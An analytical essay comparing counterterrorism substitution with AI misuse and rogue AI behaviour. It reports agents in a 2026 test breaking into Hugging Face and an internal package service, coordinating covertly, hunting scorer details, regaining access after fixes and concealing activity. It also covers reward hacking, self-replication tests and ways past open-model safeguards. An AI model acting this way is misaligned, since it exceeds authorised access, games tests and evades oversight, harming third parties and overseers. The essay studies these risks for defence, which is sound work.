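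Stewart and Mueller's distinction between stopping and deterring a bomber matters for substitution because a deterred bomber can still attack something else. They remark that his most sensible response would be to give up on airliners and choose one of the countless other targets. The benefit of deterrence is therefore only the harm he would have done on the aircraft minus the harm he does elsewhere.

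For counterterrorism as a whole, Sandler and colleagues estimated that the world got back less than ten cents for each dollar it added to its defences after September 2001, and less than four cents if the cost includes military action. Almost all of the benefit they counted comes from avoided economic losses. They assumed these losses fell by 34 per cent because the number of attacks did, which treats every attack as equally damaging even though attacks had become deadlier. The true benefit was therefore probably smaller, though it would be larger if the spending prevented a catastrophe.

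### How one attack can outweigh decades of counts

The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, almost six times as many as the next deadliest terrorist attack. Enders and Sandler put deaths from transnational terrorism in the preceding decades at 400 to 500 a year, so the attacks killed about as many people as six or seven years of such terrorism. Sandler and colleagues estimate the economic losses from the attacks at $80 billion to $90 billion, compared with about $17 billion for all transnational terrorism in an average year.

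Average deaths per attack depend heavily on how researchers classify an extreme event such as 11 September. In Duchesneau and Langlois's data, terrorist hijackings appear to be the least deadly form of attack on aviation because the aircraft seized that day are counted as suicide missions. Combining the two categories raises the average from 1.3 deaths per attack to 14, but excluding 11 September lowers it to about two. Researchers can defend any of these figures as an estimate of the harm a prevented hijacking would have done.

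The result depends just as much on which years are compared. Sandler and colleagues found 67 more deaths a year than in an earlier period that runs to the end of 2001. If that period includes 11 September, as the dates suggest, that day adds about 250 deaths a year to the earlier average. Without it, the increase would be more than 300 deaths a year. If the earlier period had covered only the five years to 2001, deaths would almost certainly appear to have fallen.

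Such an attack may have been less improbable than its size suggests. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012) used the sizes of past attacks worldwide to estimate an 11 to 35 per cent chance of at least one attack this deadly since 1968. Spread over about 40 years, this is a chance of 0.3 to 1.1 per cent a year, or an average of 9 to 32 deaths a year if each such attack kills 3,000 people. Even the lower figure is more than the roughly seven deaths a year that the 1973 measures prevented by stopping ordinary terrorist hijackings.

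The effect of hardening on the largest attacks can therefore matter more than its effect on all the others, yet it barely shows in the data. Suppose a measure halves the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The chance of going 40 years without one then rises from 67 per cent to 82 per cent. Such a period would be only slight evidence that the measure worked, and a year with a catastrophe would be only modest evidence that it did not.

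The terrorists of 2001 used hijacked aircraft, so their attacks were not a case of substitution away from hijacking. Stewart and Mueller quote the pilot Patrick Smith's argument that the hijackers exploited expectations about hijackings more than a gap in the searches. Crews had learned over decades to cooperate with hijackers, because hijackings usually ended in negotiation. Passengers on the fourth aircraft fought back once they heard what had happened to the others, and this change of attitude has protected later flights at no cost.

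Stewart and Mueller's result for cockpit doors also depends on how often catastrophes occur. If 9 to 32 people would die each year without new security, instead of 300, the doors would cost about $7 million to $28 million per life saved and would no longer be an obvious bargain. Counting economic losses strengthens the case for the doors. A 0.3 per cent chance each year of losing $85 billion is an expected loss of about $250 million a year. If the doors prevent a sixth of that, they save roughly the $40 million they cost.

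Substitution would remove little of this benefit, even if every terrorist whom the doors kept out of a cockpit carried out another attack as deadly as the second-deadliest on record. The displacement ratio would be one, but the relative harm would be only about a sixth, so the doors would still save about five-sixths as many lives as they would without substitution.

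## People who misuse AI and can change models

When a developer makes one AI model harder to misuse, someone who wanted its help with a cyberattack can try another, much as a group that can no longer hijack aircraft might turn to kidnapping. Switching models is probably easier than switching attack modes, because different models do similar work and moving between them takes few new skills. The alternatives include open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify because their developers publish the trained parameters, or weights. People can use a closed model only through an interface that its developer controls. The best closed models are more capable than the best open ones, so restricting them keeps the strongest tools from most attackers until an open model catches up, which in cybersecurity has recently taken about four to seven months.

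### What takes the place of price

Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, ban the accounts of people who misuse it, release it only to approved users, or remove dangerous material from its training data. Each measure makes an attack harder in a different way.

Suppose an attempt at some task costs an attacker c in time and computing. Bans add b per attempt, which is the cost of replacing a banned account divided by the number of attempts it lasts. The model refuses a share r of requests and succeeds at a share q of those it accepts. If attempts are independent, the attacker needs 1/[(1 − r)·q] of them on average, so the expected price of one success is

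price = (c + b) / [(1 − r)·q]

Refusals raise r, bans raise b, and removing dangerous material lowers q. Restricted release keeps outsiders from using the model unless they can steal or buy someone else's access.

In an invented example, each attempt with a closed model costs 4, and bans add another 4. The model refuses 90 per cent of requests and succeeds at 80 per cent of the rest, so each success costs an average of 8/(0.1 × 0.8) = 100. An open model that costs 1 per attempt, never refuses and succeeds a fifth of the time has an average cost of 5 per success. An attacker would already prefer the open model, so making the closed one refuse more often would not stop them. But if the open model can never do the task, its cost per success is infinite, and the closed model's safeguards matter a great deal. Restrictions on the best model therefore mainly prevent misuse for tasks that only the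 best models can do.

Open models seem to refuse very little. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes tests by the non-profit SaferAI on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks that could serve both medicine and weapons. Z.ai added safeguards to its successor, GLM-5.3, but Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past them in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts. At 64 per cent, an attacker needs about 1.6 attempts on average per accepted request. The same techniques failed against the safeguarded models of Anthropic, an American competitor of Z.ai that published the study.

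Open models are also much cheaper to run, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, and nobody can ban a person from using a model on their own computer. But GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, too many for an ordinary laptop. A casual user may give up after a chatbot refuses a request, like a shoplifter who won't travel to a distant supermarket.

### How far behind open models are

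The research group Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight model is six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses an index that combines several tests. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) give GLM-5.3 a score of 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March 2026 (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), but warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

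The table compares this with other estimates. Two come from government testers: *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and an assessment by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) and an earlier estimate by Epoch AI measure general ability.

| Source | Date | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
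|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | Best models since January | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | about 4 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

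Part of the difference comes from how the lag is measured. AISI and CAISI count from the release of a closed model to the release of an open one that matches it. Mantell and Stewart count back from October, when GLM-5.3 had already been available for almost two months. Their scores imply a lag of about five months from release to release. That figure is more useful to a developer deciding whether to restrict a model, because it estimates how long the restriction will keep similar abilities from attackers. The October figure measures how far behind an attacker with only open models was on that date.

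The lag also depends on the task. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws. It beat Anthropic's newer Fable 5, so there was no lag on that test. But when the security firm Irregular tried the model on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, it completed only three of them at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though still behind the leading models.

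If the lag stays at five months, attackers who rely on open models will have roughly the capabilities that the best closed models had five months earlier. Their abilities will keep growing, so each restriction delays a given kind of attack but does not prevent it. The lag may also be getting shorter, since AISI measured it at six to ten months through most of 2025.

### What defenders did with the delay

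Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Fasano and colleagues call it the first model that could build sophisticated exploits for software flaws from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave selected defenders access through Project Glasswing so that they could find flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model.

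They had about 20 weeks before Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 around the end of August. Fasano and colleagues treat this release as the point when comparable models became available. However, Mythos Preview scores 165 on Epoch AI's index, five points more than GLM-5.3. No open model had matched that score by 23 October, 28 weeks after the announcement.

The defenders in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, with no comparable rise in cyberattacks so far. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that by November, large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and the Linux kernel project had fixed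 more than a thousand in a month. Some of these fixes probably resulted from Glasswing, but defenders were also using other AI models, so the figures do not measure what the restriction achieved.

A few months can make a large difference when defenders have a backlog of flaws to fix. Suppose a new model can find 10,000 flaws and defenders can fix 1,500 a month. If attackers get a similar model after five months, 2,500 flaws remain. If they get it after three months, 5,500 remain.

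The time helps only once users have installed the fixes. Lee showed in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could exploit flaws in Firefox after the developers had published a fix but before users received it. Publishing thousands of fixes quickly can therefore create risks for anyone slow to update. It also strains the people who have to respond. Lambert (2026) describes in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* a rush of critical disclosures in October that overstretched emergency teams, although he takes the strain as a sign that the system was working.

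The restriction still had some value on 26 June, when Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that keeping such abilities from attackers was no longer possible. CAISI rated GLM-5.2, then probably the most capable open model, as similar in cybersecurity to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months before announcing Mythos Preview. Defenders had another two months before the weights of GLM-5.3 became available.

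Restricted release also puts defenders without access at a disadvantage. Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's argument that developers of open-source software and small security teams should have advanced tools too. Z.ai chose a much shorter restriction, giving selected security partners access for two weeks before it published the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security work. The benefit of a longer restriction depends on whether the chosen defenders maintain the software that most people use, and whether their fixes reach everyone else in time.

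### Whether attackers have switched

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributes attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell unauthorised access to models that run on someone else's computers.

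This shows that attackers have alternatives and use them, but not that they switched. Someone who starts with an open model because it is cheap has not switched from anything. The rise began just after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which is equally consistent with attackers moving from closed models to open ones and with people using AI for hacking for the first time. In the second case, a new tool has made attacks cheaper, and attacks would have risen even if no closed model had become harder to misuse.

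The illegal resellers are slightly better evidence that restrictions affect attackers' choices, because a person who could easily open his own account would have less reason to buy access from a criminal. But he might buy access to hide his identity or because stolen access is cheaper. And if he buys access to the same model that banned him, he has got around the defence, like the hijackers with plastic guns, without substituting anything.

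Attackers can also go back to working without AI. The NCSC found that attackers using AI tools were exploiting familiar weaknesses and gained no ability that a typical attacker lacked, though the tools were faster, cheaper and more persistent. Denying these attackers every AI model might reduce the number of attacks without stopping them.

Better evidence would come from following the same people before and after a ban, as Hsu and Apel did with terrorist groups. The NCSC's account does not do this. A developer can hardly do it alone, because it can no longer observe a user after closing their account. If it bans 100 attackers and other companies later recognise ten of them, at least ten have switched. The other 90 may have given up, opened accounts that nobody recognised, or downloaded an open model, which they can run without any developer knowing. Threat reports that count only banned accounts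 are therefore weak evidence of the total amount of misuse.

By the break-even rule, even complete one-for-one switching would leave a restriction useful if attackers did less damage with the weaker model.

### Weakening the alternative

Developers of open models can also make their models less useful to people who switch to them for misuse. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing its weights. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Such changes can hinder people whom account bans cannot stop, because the model they download is worse at hacking.

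The effect was small, however. If the score is the chance of success on each attempt, the average number of attempts per success rose from 1.10 to 1.23, an increase of 12 per cent. If the model instead always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at others, the change made it fail about a tenth of the tasks it could otherwise have done. These are probably the harder tasks, so losing them would matter more than a few extra attempts.

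Kimi K3.1 Pro is also far more capable than the model it replaced, which scored 33 per cent. Removing the material reduced the gain by only about a sixth. Attackers who rely on Moonshot's models are much better equipped than before, though less so than if the material had been left in.

One reason may be that hacking draws on the same abilities as ordinary programming. Z.ai reports in its description of *GLM-5.3* that the model's cyber abilities grew faster than expected as the company expanded post-training, the stage that builds on a general base model. Z.ai had also deliberately trained the model on cyber tasks, so the growth was partly intended. But if general programming practice accounts for much of it, developers cannot remove most of the risk without making their models worse at useful work.

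Other developers do not have to show the same restraint as Moonshot. Attackers can choose whichever available model suits them best, and anyone who has downloaded GLM-5.3 can keep it. Moonshot could only prevent its own model from giving attackers a better option than they already had. This still had some value, because CAISI had found Kimi K3 better at cybersecurity tasks than GLM-5.2, and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, might otherwise have become the obvious choice for hacking.

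Other people can also retrain an open model after its release. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and further training more than doubled its scores on tests of exploiting software flaws. Few attackers have Z.ai's resources, so removing dangerous material from the training data probably still makes misuse harder for most of them. Removal would work best if all the leading developers of open models did it. That would be more like cutting a terrorist group's budget than protecting a single airport.

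## AI systems that act against their developers and can change routes

Some AI systems might cause harm without anyone asking them to. A rogue AI, meaning one that acts against its developer's wishes, could copy itself to other computers, obtain money or computing power, break into networks, persuade people to help it or sabotage research. If blocking one of these routes only leads the system to take another, safeguards against particular routes achieve much less than they seem to.

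The argument that they achieve nothing has five premises:

1. A rogue AI has several pathways.
2. More than one of them would serve its aim.
3. The resources it would have used on one pathway are useful on another.
4. At least one alternative remains open after the developer closes a pathway.
5. The alternative does at least as much harm.

Closing one pathway can reduce total harm even if an AI system can switch to another. By the break-even rule, total harm falls if, for example, only four equally harmful incidents replace every ten prevented.

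### The break-in at Hugging Face

Much of the evidence on whether AI systems act against their developers and can change routes comes from an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a command line. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

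Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

METR, an independent evaluator, used AI models to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Ninety-seven showed interest in the program that scored their work, 89 in solutions or records of other attempts, and 66 in credentials or shared infrastructure more generally. None of the seven categories covered escaping from OpenAI or self-copying. METR did not check the classifications in detail. The agents broke into another company's systems to pass a test. OpenAI describes the break-in as an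 attempt to find solutions, whereas METR thinks the agents mainly sought information about the scorer.

80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* traces this kind of behaviour to training. Developers reward models for convincing them that a task is solved, and a model can learn to do that by whatever means it finds. Most of the agents in the attack therefore did harm as a side effect of pursuing something else, unlike a terrorist group that wants to cause fear.

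### How well the premises hold

Some pathways may be stages of a single route, in which case closing one would block the others too. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) breaks autonomous replication into four abilities: making money, using money or other resources to get computing power, installing copies of the model on new systems, and recognising when a strategy has failed and trying another. A system that cannot pay for computing power may have nowhere to put its copies. But stages can have substitutes. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), researchers told agents to break into a server, take login details and install a working copy of a model there. These agents did not need money, because the break-in supplied the computing power.

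Current systems may also be unable to use some pathways. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results from RepliBench, which tests the skills a model needs to copy itself. In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models were good at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install copies and keep them running. Success rates on AISI's self-replication tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions and had "not yet" seen evidence of one trying to copy itself spontaneously.

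Those results are more than a year old. The 2026 experiments covered the whole sequence from break-in to working copy, but the researchers had given the agents that task. The Claude and GPT agents also copied the weights of an open model instead of their own, which their developers keep private. The experiments therefore show more about the agents' skill than about whether a closed model could escape.

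A system with a narrow aim, like the hijackers who only wanted to reach Cuba, may have no use for most pathways. One agent that coordinated much of the work on the message board treated Hugging Face's systems as a possible route to the program it had to attack. It seemed to drop the idea once other agents found no connection, although its record ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time. But credentials and computing power are useful for almost any aim, so even agents that only needed to pass a test had reason to collect them.

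An agent may also leave a useful, technically open pathway unused for ethical reasons. During the incident, one agent found access to an email account and considered asking a researcher for private data. It reasoned that this might manipulate the researcher and asked the other agents to consent or veto the idea. METR says ethical constraints stopped the agents, although they were breaking into servers at the time. Another agent recognised the attack as malicious and refused to join, but such cases were rare.

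The assumption that resources can be transferred between attack modes holds better for AI systems than for terrorists. Terrorists' skills often suit only one attack mode, while all of an AI model's skills are in the same weights. An agent's running time also fits the fixed-budget model well because the agent cannot save it for later. If a countermeasure closes one pathway when an agent has two days left, the agent can use that time for something else.

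Access is harder to transfer to a new target than skill or time. A stolen login for one service rarely works on another, and its owner can cancel it. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, and METR quotes the reasoning of three that noticed they had lost access to services they had been using. Two decided to wait, and the third told the others that a login no longer worked. None of the quoted passages mentions moving to another target, but three agents are too few to show what most did.

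OpenAI's experience earlier that month supports the premise that another route is often open. In late June agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory, which supplied software packages to their test environments. On 5 and 6 July the company took the compromised version offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw they had used. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had found another flaw in the same software and reached the internet through it. By comparison, after airports installed metal detectors in 1973, hijackings did not rise again until 1978.

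The premise about harm is the weakest as a general rule. A system that cannot steal money might earn it through freelance work, which would usually do much less damage. Developers also have good reason to close the most dangerous routes first. But an attacker that does not care about harm can switch to a more harmful option as easily as to a less harmful one. In the budget model, hardening can raise total harm only when the attacker was not already causing as much harm as it could, which is true of agents that are only trying to pass a test.

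### Steps that several pathways share

A developer can affect several pathways at once by making a step they share harder, much as cutting a terrorist group's budget affects every kind of attack. The table applies the published breakdowns of self-copying to the wider list of pathways. Its entries are judgements about a system that starts out on its developer's computers.

| Pathway | Connection to outside systems | Stolen or paid-for access | More computing power | The model's own weights |
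|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying itself | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Obtaining computing power | Usually | Yes | This is the goal | No |
| Obtaining money | Yes | Often | No | No |
| Intruding into networks | Yes | Often | No | No |
| Persuading people | Usually | No | No | No |
| Sabotaging research | No | No | No | No |

Suppose three pathways each require the system to get past one shared barrier, with probability a, and one barrier of their own, with probability b. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one pathway works is

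P = a·[1 − (1 − b)³]

When a and b are both 0.5, P is 0.44. Closing one pathway completely lowers P to 0.38, a reduction of 14 per cent. Halving the chance of getting past the shared barrier lowers it to 0.22, a reduction of 50 per cent. The advantage of strengthening the shared barrier over closing one pathway grows with the number of pathways that depend on the barrier.

After the incident, OpenAI strengthened several shared barriers. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI lists stricter isolation, encryption of saved model versions, and monitoring of everything its agents write and do. Isolation makes it harder for a model to reach outside systems, as most pathways in the table require. Encryption protects the weights, which a model needs only for copying itself. Monitoring could in principle detect misconduct on any pathway.

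Sabotage shares the fewest steps with the other routes. An AI system that already does research for its developer can write faulty code or leave out an inconvenient result without leaving its test environment or stealing a password. If better isolation causes any switching, sabotage is therefore one of the most likely routes for the system to switch to. It may also be harder to notice than a break-in, because people make the same mistakes by accident.

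Every pathway also requires the model to keep running on someone's computers, and the agents in the incident ran on OpenAI's computers. By 23 July the company had shut down nearly all work with the internal model family involved, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. A government has no comparable way to stop every member of a terrorist group at once.

A developer cannot switch off a copy of its model that runs somewhere the developer does not control. Self-copying therefore complements every other pathway by making it harder to stop. Preventing self-copying would be valuable even if copying did no harm by itself. The same is true of preventing theft of a model's weights, since a thief can run the model after its developer has switched it off.

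### Searching for alternatives and getting caught

Looking for another route takes an AI system very little effort. Many copies of a model can try different approaches at the same time, whereas terrorists may be slow to learn a new method. If each agent works separately and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way past a new barrier, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 per cent with ten agents and 70 per cent with 1,200. If the successful agent shares its discovery, all 1,200 can use it.

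Discoveries spread quickly during the incident. On 10 July one agent found 14 Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. The next day, after an agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent. Some discoveries remained usable after the agents that made them were gone. On 19 July agents running a different OpenAI model regained administrator access to the package service using material earlier agents had left there.

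The calculation exaggerates the advantage of running many copies of the same model, because they tend to produce the same ideas and miss the same things. On 9 July two agents independently gained the same kind of access to the machines running their tests. The coordinating agent reported "too many duplicate efforts". A thousand copies may therefore explore fewer options than a much smaller group of people with varied training.

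More attempts also create more chances of getting caught. Let s be the probability that an attempt succeeds, and d the probability that it alerts the developer, who then stops every copy. If neither happens, the agents try again. The probability P that success comes before an alert satisfies

P = s + (1 − s − d)·P, so P = s/(s + d)

The number of agents does not affect the result, because extra agents speed up success and discovery equally. The agents succeed first half the time if an alert is as likely as a success, and 9 per cent of the time if it is ten times as likely. Agents can lower the likelihood of an alert, d, by concealing what they do, which some in the incident tried.

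The formula assumes that the developer acts on every alert, but OpenAI did not. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package service as a message board, and decided that they did not need to stop the run. When the service crashed on 4 July, OpenAI repaired it and restarted the tests. The company stopped the tests altogether only after another alert on 19 July. If staff act on one alert in three, the 9 per cent in the example becomes 23 per cent.

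AI systems can look for alternatives with far less effort than terrorists can, but they are also easier to stop all at once. A terrorist who is caught may know only a few other members, so the rest of the group can carry on. When an AI agent is caught, the developer knows which model it was running and can shut down every copy on its own computers. The speed of that shutdown may affect whether switching succeeds more than the number of available routes does.

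### Which evidence shows a switch

Showing substitution requires evidence that one option became harder, or appeared to, and that this led the same system to choose another. In the clearest example from the incident, agents changed course because of a safeguard that did not exist. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the expected answer for any task. METR believes they could have submitted these answers for full marks. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and thought the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended software flaw. They therefore began looking for other ways to pass, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of those efforts.

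The agents' belief in a check that did not exist thus seems to have turned them from a cheat that would have spoiled a test result to a break-in at another company. The break-in was so much more harmful that even a very low displacement ratio would have raised total harm. In their reasoning, the agents cited the supposed check as their reason for looking further, which is better evidence of a switch than two counts that move in opposite directions. Still, nobody ran the same agents without that belief, and some might have attacked Hugging Face anyway, since many were also interested in credentials for general use.

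Agents also changed direction when an option became easier. Hundreds left other projects on 11 July after one of them found a way into Hugging Face's servers. A positive cross-price elasticity would predict this, because an easier attack drew time away from the alternatives. The attack on Hugging Face was already fading when the company shut the agents out on 13 July. Its main coordinators had stopped running early on 12 July, and it had revealed little about the scorer. The shutout therefore may not explain why agents had returned to attacking OpenAI's package service by 13 July.

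Between 5 and 8 July, agents found a second flaw in the package service. This is closer to the hijackers' use of plastic guns, because the agents got around the defence without changing pathways. These agents had not necessarily tried the old route first. OpenAI had trained the model behind them while agents could reach the internet and leave messages through the package service, so the model may have learned to look there.

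### Whether one kind of misconduct encourages another

Different kinds of misconduct may also be complements. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested a limited version of this idea. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Vaid gave each agent a programming problem with one faulty test, so correct code always failed. Agents were instructed not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete as specified.

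When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams that kept a shared record of their work, 94 per cent of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34 per cent of the agents that saw them in the record cheated. The response varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

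Vaid then gave agents a second problem with an empty record. Among those that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, 70 per cent cheated on the new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first record had also been empty. Since the experiment controlled what each group saw, this is good evidence that the earlier cheat caused the difference. Hiding that cheat from the first group would have prevented more than half of the group's cheating on the second problem, which is a diffusion of benefits from one task to another.

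The effect mostly disappeared when the agent changed. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, where cheating had spread between neighbours on the first problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second. Clearing an agent's memory between tasks may therefore prevent much of the carry-over. The message board in the OpenAI incident instead allowed carry-over by preserving discoveries after individual agents had stopped.

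Vaid's agents repeated one kind of cheating on a new problem, so the experiments do not show that cheating leads to theft or sabotage. They also do not test whether an agent that cannot cheat in one way will try another. However, Vaid cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, which found that a model that learned to game its training score also misbehaved in other ways. If learning to cheat causes other misconduct, developers who prevent cheating during training should reduce both, but blocking one route after training does not remove the tendencies the model has already learned.

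OpenAI's training records show only a correlation between cheating and attempts to explore systems outside the task. Cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the model behind the attack, and in one of those runs the exploring did too. But training had sometimes rewarded both, so they could have increased together without either contributing to the other. In that case, removing the opportunities to cheat might have left the exploring unchanged.

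Developers can also try to change what a model is inclined to do, an option governments hardly have with terrorists. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra describes a new test, based on the incident, that gives models difficult or impossible tasks. Without OpenAI's product safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised targets in 48 per cent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. This is a large improvement on the behaviour that led to the break-in, but the test does not measure whether other misconduct rose or fell.

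A result of zero also does not rule out rare failures. If the test had 100 independent cases, a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent would still be plausible. Among 10,000 agents facing similar tasks, up to 300 would then go beyond their targets. Even a rate of 0.1 per cent would mean ten such agents. The incident also showed how quickly one agent's discovery can reach hundreds of others.

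OpenAI's November 2026 results for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol look more like substitution. These models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file. The results come from different tests, and the new models may differ from the old one in many ways. A model that stops taking forbidden shortcuts may also get stuck more often, and so have more obstacles it could fail to mention. The two changes could then be connected even if the model had not replaced one kind of misconduct with another.

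Researchers could measure substitution much more directly in AI systems than in terrorism, because they can run the same model on the same tasks repeatedly. They could leave a pathway open in 1,000 runs, close it in another 1,000 and count every kind of misconduct in both. If intrusions fell from 100 to 20 and other incidents rose from 50 to 74, the displacement ratio would be 24/80, or 0.3. The count would need to include unexpected conduct, such as the message board that OpenAI had not expected its agents to build.
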